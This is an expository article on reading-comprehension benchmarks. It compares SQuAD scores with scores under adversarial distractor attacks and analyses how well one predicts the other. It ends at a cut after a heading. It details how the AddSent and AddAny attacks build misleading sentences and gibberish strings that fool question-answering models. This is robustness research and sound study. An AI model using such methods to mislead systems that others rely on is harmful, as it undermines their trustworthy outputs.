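# In-distribution and adversarial accuracy in reading comprehension

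## What the two scores measure

Reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a passage of text. The best-known test is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which came out in 2016 with a baseline program that scored 51.0 out of 100. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020) gives the top leaderboard score in August 2020 as 95.4, compared with 91.2 for human readers. These are in-distribution scores, meaning that the test questions came from the same process as the questions the systems learned from. Adversarial accuracy is the score on questions that someone has altered or written to make systems fail, but that people can still answer. The two scores can differ widely. When *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a misleading sentence to the passages, the average score of sixteen published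 systems fell from 75 to 36.

How well in-distribution accuracy predicts adversarial accuracy depends partly on how researchers mark answers, what they allow the adversary to do, and how they measure a drop in accuracy.

### The task and the data

Each SQuAD question comes with one paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer is always a span, an unbroken run of words in that paragraph. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduces the dataset with an example paragraph describing precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to see that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place. A system gets no list of choices and must pick from all the spans in the paragraph, but it never has to decide whether the paragraph answers the question, because in SQuAD the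 paragraph always does.

Rajpurkar and colleagues built the dataset from 536 articles, sampled at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia as ranked by links. They cut these into 23,215 paragraphs and paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers. They asked workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting on the web page. The workers wrote 107,785 questions. The researchers split the articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. For each development and test question, they collected at least two more answers from other workers, so that a system could match any of several reasonable answers.

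Training and test questions share a distribution because the data is split at random. They share it only approximately, as Jia points out, because each article falls wholly on one side of the split, so systems are tested on articles they weren't trained on. But the encyclopedia, the instructions, the web page and the question writers' habits are the same on both sides, and a system that has learned one of those habits will score higher on the test because of it. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) checked how repeatable the data collection process is by running it again on 48 new Wikipedia articles. Systems' scores on the new questions differed from their old ones by 1.5 points on average.

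### Marking an answer

SQuAD has two marking schemes, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision *P*, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that the system found:

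$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". Without "the", the reference has four words. Both of the system's words are in the reference, so *P* = 1. They make up two of its four words, so *R* = 1/2. F1 is then 2/3, or 67 on the usual 0 to 100 scale, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. A system's overall F1 is the average over all questions.

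The monsoon pair comes from real disagreements between people. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others' and got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the first version of the test. Most of the mismatches were harmless, like the monsoon pair, so F1 is the fairer measure for most purposes. Scores below are F1 unless otherwise stated.

The usual human score of 91.2 makes "human level" easier for systems to reach. People are marked against one fewer reference answer than systems are, which Jia notes puts people at a slight disadvantage. Miller and colleagues answered about a thousand of the original questions themselves, after practising on 500 training questions with the answers available. They scored 95.1, level with the best system they tested.

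### Altering the test

Write *p* for a passage, *q* for a question, *a* for its answer and *f* for a system, and let *v* be the F1 that the system earns on one example. Ordinary accuracy over a test set *D* is the plain average:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a),\,f\big)$$

Jia and Liang define an adversary *A* as a function that takes an example, and optionally the system too, and returns a new example. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the adversary has been at work:

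$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big)$$

An adversarial example must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge the stated answer correct, and it must stay somehow "close" to the original. Validity matters more, because without it a lower score could simply mean that the adversary had changed the right answer.

One of Jia and Liang's examples is a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, whose uncles paid for him to leave Gospić for Prague in January 1880. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The adversary adds a sentence, called a distractor, to the end of the otherwise unchanged paragraph. It reads "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The distractor is about a different person and year, so the answer is still Prague, but the system under test changed its answer to Chicago. Jia and Liang's main test, AddSent,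 tries up to five distractors per question and keeps the one on which the system does worst. Their AddOneSent test picks one at random.

The optional *f* in the formula affects whether systems are tested on the same passages. AddSent consults each system to find the sentence it handles worst, so two systems with AddSent scores of 35 and 40 have usually been tested on different passages. AddOneSent uses one fixed set of passages for every system. In both tests, the adversary returns the original example when it has no usable distractor, so the average includes some unaltered examples.

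A natural distribution shift is a change in the test data that nobody designed to fool a model. Miller and colleagues applied SQuAD's data collection procedure to New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, and used whatever questions the workers wrote. Jia draws a related formal distinction between random and worst-case alterations. A system's loss is the average over random alterations but the maximum over worst-case ones, so in the worst case it gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly under every allowed alteration. AddOneSent falls between natural shift and the worst case because its added sentences are meant to mislead, but it doesn't search for the most damaging one.

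Natural shifts can reduce accuracy at least as much as adversarial ones. Jia cites an experiment by Yogatama and colleagues in which BERT, a widely used language model, was trained on SQuAD and scored 86.5 on it but 35.6 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions matched automatically with web documents. TriviaQA's difficulty does not explain the drop, because a BERT model scored 72.5 on it when the training data included TriviaQA questions.

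### Counting the drop

The simplest measure is the gap, which is the ordinary score minus the adversarial score, in points. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) averages this gap over the attacks tested. The relative drop divides the gap by the ordinary score. *PromptRobust* (2023), a test of language models with altered instructions, introduced it as the "performance drop rate" because absolute drops may not be meaningfully comparable when models start from different scores. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) still uses it.

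These two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Of the sixteen systems Jia and Liang tested, an ensemble (several trained copies voting together) of the neural network ReasoNet had the highest ordinary score, and the logistic regression baseline from the original SQuAD paper had the lowest.

| System | Test | Ordinary F1 | Adversarial F1 | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
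| ReasoNet ensemble | AddSent | 81.1 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 51% |
| Logistic regression | AddSent | 50.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 54% |
| ReasoNet ensemble | AddOneSent | 81.1 | 49.8 | 31.3 | 39% |
| Logistic regression | AddOneSent | 50.4 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 40% |

The size of a drop means little without the two scores used to calculate it. Logistic regression is much more robust than ReasoNet when measured by the gap between the scores, but slightly less robust when measured by the relative drop. The gap favors logistic regression because its starting score is low, and a system that starts at 50 cannot drop by more than 50. The adversarial score is not enough on its own either. *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2024) cautions that a low score under attack may only reflect a model that was weak to begin with. Still, ReasoNet is the better choice of the two for passages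 with distractors, because it scores at least 16 points higher on both tests.

Another approach is to take only the questions the system first answered correctly and measure the share it now gets wrong. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) calls such a measure the "attack success rate", although other papers use that name more loosely. Jia and Liang restricted their error analysis in the same way, to isolate mistakes the adversary had caused. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) gives a more recent example using MMLU-Pro exam questions. When the questions came in pairs, the small model GPT-4o mini correctly answered only a third of those it had previously solved, a conditional error rate of about two thirds.

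The two averages don't determine the conditional error rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under attack. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before the attack and 40 after, with each answer marked simply right or wrong. The relative drop is 50%. If all 40 were also correct before the attack, the system has lost 40 of its original 80 correct answers, so the conditional error rate is also 50%. If 5 of the 40 were wrong before, it has lost 45 of the 80, or 56%. With right-or-wrong marking, the conditional error rate is never below the relative drop, and it is higher whenever the attack turns some wrong answers into right ones.

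### The worst of several tries

AddSent's habit of keeping the worst result has a cost that is easy to overlook. Imagine a reader who makes a careless mistake on 5% of showings, independently each time, and whom distractors do not affect at all. Show that reader five versions of each question and count the question as failed if any one answer is wrong. The failure rate is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

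so a reader who is right 95% of the time appears to be right 77% of the time. Independence is the extreme case. If the reader always stumbled on the same questions, the rate would stay at 5%, and real readers presumably fall somewhere between.

Jia and Liang ran into this problem when they tested people. They showed each passage to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 on AddSent. Most of the 13.1-point drop on AddSent disappears when there is only one distractor, and chance alone could explain a drop of that size. If one treats the 7.4 points that people lost on the original passages as an independent error rate (a rough reading, given partial credit), five tries would produce a loss of about 32 points, more than the 20.5 points people lost on AddSent. The wrong answers also fit this explanation. When people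 had been right on the original passage and wrong on AddSent, only 27.3% of their answers came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang therefore treat the 3.4-point drop on AddOneSent as the more meaningful figure for people.

The same caution applies to systems, although a program that always gives the same answer to the same input does not make random mistakes. Five distractors make five different inputs, and an erratic program may get one wrong for reasons that have little to do with the distractor's meaning. ReasoNet's accuracy dropped 41.7 points on AddSent and 31.3 on AddOneSent, so about 10 points of the AddSent drop came from picking the worst sentence, and the other 31 did not. Those 10 points could arise because the worst sentence really was more misleading or because the system had more chances to go wrong.

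### What "poorly predicts" can mean

The claim that SQuAD scores poorly predict scores on harder tests can mean three things. Scores may fall, so that a system with 90 on SQuAD gets much less on the harder test. The ranking of systems may change. Or a gain on SQuAD may bring little gain on the harder test. People often treat these as interchangeable, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Miller and colleagues tested systems on questions about Amazon reviews, a natural shift, and four of those systems show how one of these claims can hold when another does not. The four are BiDAF, a neural network from 2016, and BERT and two XLNet variants, later systems that learned from large amounts of general text before training on SQuAD.

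| System | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Gap | Rank on SQuAD | Rank on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 1 | 5 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 2 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 8 | 8 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 93 | 95 |

All four models scored 9 to 21 points lower on Amazon than on SQuAD, so the SQuAD score itself was a poor estimate of the Amazon score. The ranking held up well between BiDAF and BERT, and BERT's lead grew from 15.5 points on SQuAD to 24.6 on Amazon. The ranking was much less reliable at the very top, where XLNet went from 0.2 points ahead of its sibling model on SQuAD to 4.0 points behind it on Amazon.

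Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, use Kendall's tau to measure whether two tests rank systems in the same order, and Pearson's *r* to measure whether the two sets of scores lie close to a straight line. Across 20 system designs, they found a tau of 0.87 between SQuAD and NewsQA, a set of questions on news articles, so roughly 93% of pairs of designs kept their order. Because they trained each design separately on each dataset, the result concerns whether a design that works well on one dataset also works well when trained on the other. It does not show that a system trained only on SQuAD does well on news, and they say that such systems do poorly on other datasets.

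Neither tau nor *r* measures how far scores fall. If an attack took 30 points off every system's score, both would equal 1. They would also equal 1 if an attack halved every score, although a ten-point gain on the ordinary test would then correspond to only a five-point gain on the adversarial one. Measuring how much of a gain carries over also requires the slope of the line relating adversarial scores to ordinary ones.

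## Sixteen published systems tested with distractor sentences, 2017

Measuring how much of a gain on SQuAD carries over to a harder test requires scores on both tests for many systems. Jia and Liang collected such scores in 2017 by running sixteen published systems on 1,000 SQuAD questions, with and without distractor sentences. They drew the questions at random from the development set because the test set is not public.

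Jia and Liang designed the attacks using four of the sixteen systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, both neural networks from 2016. They tested the other twelve only after finishing the design, so those results show whether the attacks work on systems that were not used to design them.

### Writing a distractor

AddSent, the main attack, produces its distractors in four steps. The question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" illustrates each step.

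The first step changes the question so that a sentence built from it cannot answer the original. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with close neighbors in GloVe, a table of word positions in which words used in similar ways lie near each other. Replacing "Tesla" with "Tadakatsu" and "1880" with "1881" gives "What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881?" If the program finds nothing to replace, it returns the original example.

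The second step supplies a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, most of them grammatical labels or kinds of name that standard software can detect, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. For Prague, a city, the fake answer is Chicago. The types are crude, so some of the distractors are strange. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the software classified the answer only as a proper noun, so the fake answer was Central Park and the distractor became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

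In the third step, about 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The rules depend on an automatic analysis of the question's grammar, which is sometimes wrong, and they do not cover every construction. For the Tesla question, they produced "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881."

In the fourth step, five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer. One corrected version was "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." In their talk slides, Jia and Liang show others, such as "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881." The candidates for a question are thus rewordings of the same misleading sentence. AddSent and AddOneSent differ only in how they choose among them.

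The distractor always goes at the end of the passage. Jia and Liang call this choice somewhat arbitrary, but they avoided the beginning because readers expect a paragraph's first sentence to introduce its topic, and the middle because a sentence inserted there could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

Not every question received a distractor. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 1,787 items in the AddOneSent test file and 3,560 in the AddSent file, including unaltered originals. If both files contain all 1,000 originals, 787 questions received at least one distractor and 213 received none. The altered questions had an average of 3.3 approved sentences each, out of a maximum of five.

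### Searching for harmful gibberish

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text make sense and searches for any ten words that make a particular system fail. The search starts with ten words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in a standard collection of English, then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 randomly chosen common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most hurts the system's performance.

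To measure harm, the search needs the system's probabilities for all its possible answers. Let *s* be the current string of ten words, and let *s*<sub>*i*→*x*</sub> be the same string with the word *x* in position *i*. For a set of candidate words *W*, the search picks

$$w_i = \arg\min_{x \in W}\ \sum_{\hat a} P_f\big(\hat a \mid p + s_{i \to x},\, q\big)\; F_1(\hat a, a)$$

The sum is the average F1 the system would get if it drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The search could not easily use the F1 of the top answer alone, because most single-word changes don't change the top answer. A change that makes the right answer less probable lowers the sum even when the system still gives that answer, so the sum can measure the search's progress.

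The search stops as soon as the system's answer scores zero. If the score is still above zero after three rounds through the positions, the search adds four new random strings and improves all five for up to three more rounds. A ten-word question provides up to 30 candidates per position, so one round on one string can take 300 trials, and a full search takes thousands.

For the Tesla question, the search against the BiDAF ensemble found "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the ensemble answered "medical". Because such strings reuse many of the question's words, Jia and Liang also ran a variant called AddCommon, which may use only the common words. For the same question, it found "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the answer changed to "york hotel".

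AddAny and AddCommon need a system's output probabilities, which some of the published systems don't supply, so Jia and Liang ran the two methods only on the four systems they had used during development.

| System | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
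| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

AddAny reduced the average score to 6.7, so for nearly every question some string of ten words made the system fail. The BiDAF ensemble had the highest score of the four systems without distractors and the lowest under AddAny. AddCommon lowered scores about as much as AddOneSent, to an average of 46.1 against 43.4, but it needed a long search, whereas AddOneSent chooses its sentence without querying the model.

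### Whether one system's distractors fool another

A search that runs thousands of trials against one system may find a flaw that no other system has. Jia and Liang checked for this by giving each of the four systems the distractors chosen for the other three.

The AddAny strings mostly did not transfer between systems. Strings built against the single Match-LSTM cut its score to 7.6, but the BiDAF ensemble still scored 60.9 on them. Even the Match-LSTM ensemble, which combines models of the same design, scored 54.1. AddAny's average of 6.7 therefore shows that each system has inputs that make it fail, but it is weak evidence of a misunderstanding that the systems share.

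AddSent's sentences transferred much better. The BiDAF ensemble scored 46.9 with random sentences, 39.1 with sentences chosen against the single Match-LSTM, and 34.2 with sentences chosen against itself, so more than half of the extra damage carried over to a different design. In all twelve pairings of one system with another's distractors, the borrowed sentences did more harm than random ones. Some wordings of the same distractor therefore seem to mislead several systems more than other wordings do, which helps to explain why AddSent scores are lower than AddOneSent scores. If a sentence were worst for one system only by chance, it should do no more harm to a different system than a random sentence would.

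The attack also worked on the twelve systems that were not used to design it. Under AddSent, their average fell from 75.4 to 38.1, a drop of 37 points, compared with 44 for the four development systems. The attack may be slightly tuned to BiDAF and Match-LSTM, but tuning does not explain most of its effect.

The overall fall from 75.4 to 36.4 understates what a distractor does when there is one, because the systems keep their ordinary scores on the 213 or so unaltered questions. If those questions are about as easy as the others, the average on the altered ones is

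$$\frac{36.4 - 0.213 \times 75.4}{0.787} \approx 26$$

### Whether the test is fair

To check that the distractors had not changed the correct answers, Jia and Liang read 100 AddSent examples that the BiDAF ensemble had answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. One distractor could pass for an answer to the question because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which did not change the meaning enough. Seven others had small grammatical errors but were not hard to understand. In 100 AddAny failures, they found that none of the added strings, which are gibberish, conflicted with the correct answer.

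The examples were drawn from the system's failures, where bad distractors should be most common, because a distractor that really does answer the question would lead even a good reader to give an answer that is marked wrong. One bad distractor in 100 is too few to explain a 39-point drop.

People did not do badly on the distractor sentences, as they would have if the sentences were simply confusing. With one randomly chosen distractor, people's score dropped by 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems' scores dropped by 28.8 on average. People's score dropped more on AddSent, but repeated chances to make a careless mistake could account for most of that larger drop, even though the altered questions had an average of 3.3 distractors rather than five.

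Jia and Liang found that 96.6% of the four development systems' new mistakes came from the distractor sentence, compared with only 27.3% of people's.

The human results don't show how people avoid being misled by the distractors. Some may compare the names and dates. Others may notice that a sentence about Tadakatsu doesn't belong in a paragraph about Tesla and skip it. A distractor written to blend in with the passage might mislead more of these readers. This matters less for judging the systems, since either method would have led to the correct answer, which the passage states.

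### What made a system fail or succeed

Jia and Liang examined 100 failures by the BiDAF ensemble to see how the distractor differed from a sentence that would answer the question. In 75 cases a name had changed, in 33 a word had been replaced by its opposite, and in 17 a number or date was different. Some sentences had several changes. A few differences arose because crowdworkers had done more than correct the grammar. One question asked how Kenya curbs corruption, and the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption". The ensemble answered "corruption", which would not answer the question even if it were about Tanzania.

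Researchers still use these sentences. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) classifies the mistakes of ELECTRA-small, a compact language model from 2020, and lists two main kinds, confusion over negation (40.4%) and swapped names or other entities (29.9%). The two studies use different categories, so the percentages do not show a trend, but swapped names appear in both.

BiDAF also gave some very long wrong answers. It chooses the first and last words of an answer independently, so an answer can begin in the original text and end in the distractor. In 5.0% of the single model's failures, the answer had more than 29 words, the length of the longest real answer in the development set. Match-LSTM works similarly but has a fixed rule against long answers.

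Two features of the question affected whether a system still answered correctly after a distractor sentence was added. One was whether the question repeated a phrase from the passage. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble continued to answer correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it began to get wrong.

An example from Jia and Liang's talk suggests why. A passage about Huguenot settlers in the Cape reports that quite a few arrived as late as 1700, and "thereafter, the numbers declined". The question is "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?" The distractor is "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675." It is about different people, but it shares more words with the question than the true evidence does, and in nearly the same order. With the distractor added, the BiDAF ensemble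 changed its answer from 1700 to 1675. If the question had copied its wording from the passage, the true evidence would have matched it at least as well as the distractor did.

The ensemble also succeeded more often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. Changing one word of a short question may remove most of the distractor's resemblance to it, while a long question has many other words that stay the same, so the distractor still looks much like it.

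Both effects are what one would expect if the systems selected the part of the passage that most resembles the question. But they are only correlations, because Jia and Liang did not vary length or overlap while holding everything else fixed. Short questions may differ from long ones in other ways.

### Overstability

Jia and Liang call the weakness that AddSent exploits overstability. An overstable system fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. They contrast this with the oversensitivity of image classifiers. Their slides reproduce an example in which researchers added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but the classifier changed its label from panda to gibbon, with 99% confidence.

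The two weaknesses are mirror images. Write *o*(*x*) for what a person makes of an input and *D*(*x*) for what the system makes of it, and let *x*′ be a slightly changed version of *x*. Then

$$\text{oversensitive:}\quad o(x) = o(x'),\ \ D(x) \neq D(x')$$

$$\text{overstable:}\quad o(x) \neq o(x'),\ \ D(x) = D(x')$$

The sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" does not answer the question about Tesla. A system that accepts it has failed to distinguish it from "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880", which would answer the question.

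Under these definitions, the failure is overstability if *x* is the single sentence, but oversensitivity if *x* is the whole passage, because the system's answer changes when the distractor is added even though the correct answer is still Prague. Jia and Liang apply the term "overstability" to the sentence. This choice is more informative because it suggests that the system gave too little weight to the name and the date.

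This explanation works less well for gibberish, because a string of ten common words is not a near miss for anything. One AddCommon example in Jia and Liang's slides asks which act is used to judge the sanity of people who wish to sit in the Scottish Parliament. The added string begins "english our programs industry" and names no act, yet it caused the BiDAF ensemble to switch from the correct answer, the Mental Health Act of 2003, to the British Nationality Act of 1981, which the original passage mentions elsewhere. Meaningless text changed which part of the passage the system chose, which looks like oversensitivity. Jia and Liang acknowledge in the slides that some errors are "more unintuitive" than others.

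Other language systems are also oversensitive. Jia tested BERT on six tasks of classifying sentences or pairs of sentences. Small typing errors, chosen to do the most harm, cut its average accuracy from 86.2% to 6.6%.

Overstability also occurs in image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) shows that they can miss changes that matter, and treats this as the counterpart of oversensitivity to changes that don't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that reducing one problem can worsen the other. Its examples are handwritten digits altered so that people read a different number. Classifiers trained to ignore small changes labeled many of these images differently from people, and classifiers that were more robust to small changes did so more often. A reading system trained to ignore small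 differences in wording might similarly become worse at detecting a change from 1880 to 1881.

Jia traces the overstability of SQuAD systems partly to the dataset's guarantee that every passage contains the answer, so a system only has to find the span that seems most related to the question. When a paragraph mentions only one city, a system can usually answer a question that asks for a city without using details such as who moved there or when, but AddSent adds a distractor sentence that mentions a second city.

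### Predicting one score from the other

The sixteen systems can be used to test how well SQuAD scores predict adversarial scores. The gaps in the table are for AddSent.

| System | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | Gap | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 49.8 |
| SEDT, ensemble | 80.1 | 35.0 | 45.1 | 46.5 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 46.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
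| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 47.7 |
| jNet | 78.6 | 37.9 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 56.0 |
| ReasoNet, single | 78.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 50.3 |
| Multi-Perspective Context Matching | 77.0 | 40.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| SEDT, single | 76.9 | 33.9 | 43.0 | 44.8 |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 39.5 | 36.7 | 49.5 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 46.0 | 41.8 |
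| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 44.1 | 39.0 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 37.8 | 31.5 | 45.1 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 30.4 |

No system came close to the human scores of 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. The single-model Mnemonic Reader did best, at 46.6 and 56.0, and Jia and Liang suspect that its advantage came from a layer relating distant parts of the passage. Six other systems matched or exceeded its SQuAD score of 78.5, but none beat it on AddSent.

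Dynamic Chunk Reader is the clearest example of SQuAD accuracy failing to predict adversarial accuracy. The ReasoNet ensemble scores 11.8 points higher than it on SQuAD but only 1.6 higher under AddSent. The SEDT (Structural Embedding of Dependency Trees) ensemble scores 10.8 points higher on SQuAD but 2.8 lower under AddSent. Of the fourteen systems that outscore Dynamic Chunk Reader on SQuAD, seven score below it under AddSent.

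Jia and Liang do not report a correlation, but it can be calculated from their table. Across the sixteen systems, Pearson's *r* between SQuAD and AddSent scores is about 0.66 (R² = 0.43), so a linear fit on SQuAD scores accounts for 43% of the variation in AddSent scores. Much of this correlation comes from logistic regression, which scores far below the others on SQuAD and is last on both tests. Without it, *r* drops to about 0.41 and R² to 0.17.

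The AddSent scores of the remaining fifteen systems have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Predicting them from the SQuAD scores with the best-fitting straight line still leaves a typical error of about 5.0 points, so knowing the SQuAD score barely helps. The SQuAD ranking does little better, since 40 of the 105 possible pairs of these systems change order under AddSent and one pair ties. When Liu and colleagues compared SQuAD with NewsQA, only about 7% of pairs changed order, although they retrained each design on NewsQA.

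The search for the worst sentence may add some noise to AddSent scores, and SQuAD scores do predict AddOneSent scores better, with *r* about 0.81 when the logistic regression system is included and 0.56 when it is not. But the two attacks rank the systems in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.97, so noise from the search does not explain why some systems do unexpectedly well or badly under AddSent.

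Fifteen systems are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A conventional 95% interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.13 to 0.76, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. Even that interval is too narrow, because ten of the fifteen systems are single and ensemble versions of the same five designs. Jia and Liang say that 1,000 questions are enough for effects as large as theirs, and that is true of a 39-point drop. But chance alone gives a score near 40 a standard error of about 1.5 points, so Dynamic Chunk Reader's 2.8-point lead over the SEDT ensemble could be due to chance. The disappearance of a lead of nearly 11 points is much harder to explain that way.

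Those five designs do permit a cleaner comparison, since the two versions of each differ mainly in how many trained copies vote.

| Design | Ensemble's gain on SQuAD | Ensemble's gain on AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| Match-LSTM | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| SEDT | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| ReasoNet | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Voting among copies of a model added an average of 3.0 points to the SQuAD score and 0.5 to the AddSent score. It corrects mistakes that the copies don't share, but copies of one design trained on the same data are probably misled by the same distractors. Other ways of gaining points on SQuAD may carry over better to AddSent. The best-fit line through the fifteen systems rises by about 0.66 points on AddSent for each point on SQuAD, but the scatter makes this slope very uncertain.

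The narrow range of the scores also lowers the correlation. Apart from logistic regression, all the systems score within 12 points of one another on SQuAD, and eleven of them within five points. Within so narrow a range, differences in design can easily outweigh differences in general strength. The correlation might differ over a wider range. Logistic regression, much the weakest system on SQuAD, came last under both attacks. Jia reports that a much stronger later system, a BERT ensemble, scored 91.5 on SQuAD and 61.1 under AddSent, higher than all sixteen on both.

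## More than 100 leaderboard systems on the same test, 2018 to 2020

The sixteen systems from 2017 had SQuAD scores too close together to show how a large improvement on SQuAD affects accuracy under attack. Much stronger systems soon appeared, and Jia ran the same two attacks on five of them.

| System | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | Gap | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ensemble | 91.5 | 61.1 | 30.4 | 70.7 |
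| SLQA, ensemble | 87.9 | 54.8 | 33.1 | 64.2 |
| r-net+, ensemble | 87.4 | 52.8 | 34.6 | 63.4 |
| FusionNet, ensemble | 85.9 | 51.4 | 34.5 | 60.7 |
| SAN, single | 84.4 | 46.6 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 13.1 | 89.2 |

The five systems rank in the same order on all three tests. SAN, the weakest, ties the best AddSent score of 2017, and the other four beat that score. The BERT ensemble leads the BiDAF ensemble by 11.5 points on SQuAD and by more than twice as much on the adversarial tests, with leads of 26.9 points on AddSent and 23.8 on AddOneSent.

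BERT scores within 1.1 points of people on the ordinary questions but more than 18 points below them on both attacks. About a fifth of the AddSent questions have no distractor, so BERT's score on those that do is probably closer to 53 than to its overall AddSent score of 61.

### A line through twenty systems

Jia's five systems and the fifteen neural networks of 2017 make twenty, enough to fit a rough trend. (Logistic regression is a different kind of program and so far below the rest that it would dominate the fit.) The usual method is least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. For these twenty systems it gives

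$$\widehat{\text{AddSent}} \approx 1.35 \times \text{SQuAD} - 66.3$$

The slope, 1.35, means that a system one point better on SQuAD is on average 1.35 points better under AddSent. How closely the systems follow the line is a separate matter, and R² measures it. If *y* is a system's actual AddSent score, *ŷ* the score on the line and *ȳ* the average of all the systems, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

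R² is 1 if every system lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than always guessing the average. It is 0.71 here. For the fifteen networks of 2017 alone, it was 0.17 and the slope was 0.66.

The distance between a system's actual score and the line is its residual.

| System | SQuAD | AddSent on the line | Actual AddSent | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ensemble | 91.5 | 57.3 | 61.1 | +3.8 |
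| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 40.5 | 46.2 | +5.7 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 39.7 | 46.6 | +6.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 35.5 | 29.4 | −6.1 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 30.1 | 27.3 | −2.8 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 27.3 | 37.8 | +10.5 |

BERT has by far the best AddSent score of the twenty systems, but its SQuAD score predicts most of that advantage. BERT beats its prediction by about 3.8 points, less than Mnemonic Reader does, although Mnemonic Reader's AddSent score is some 15 points lower. BERT is so far out at one end that it pulls the fitted line toward itself. A line fitted to the other nineteen systems would miss BERT by about 5.4 points.

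### Why a narrow range lowers a correlation

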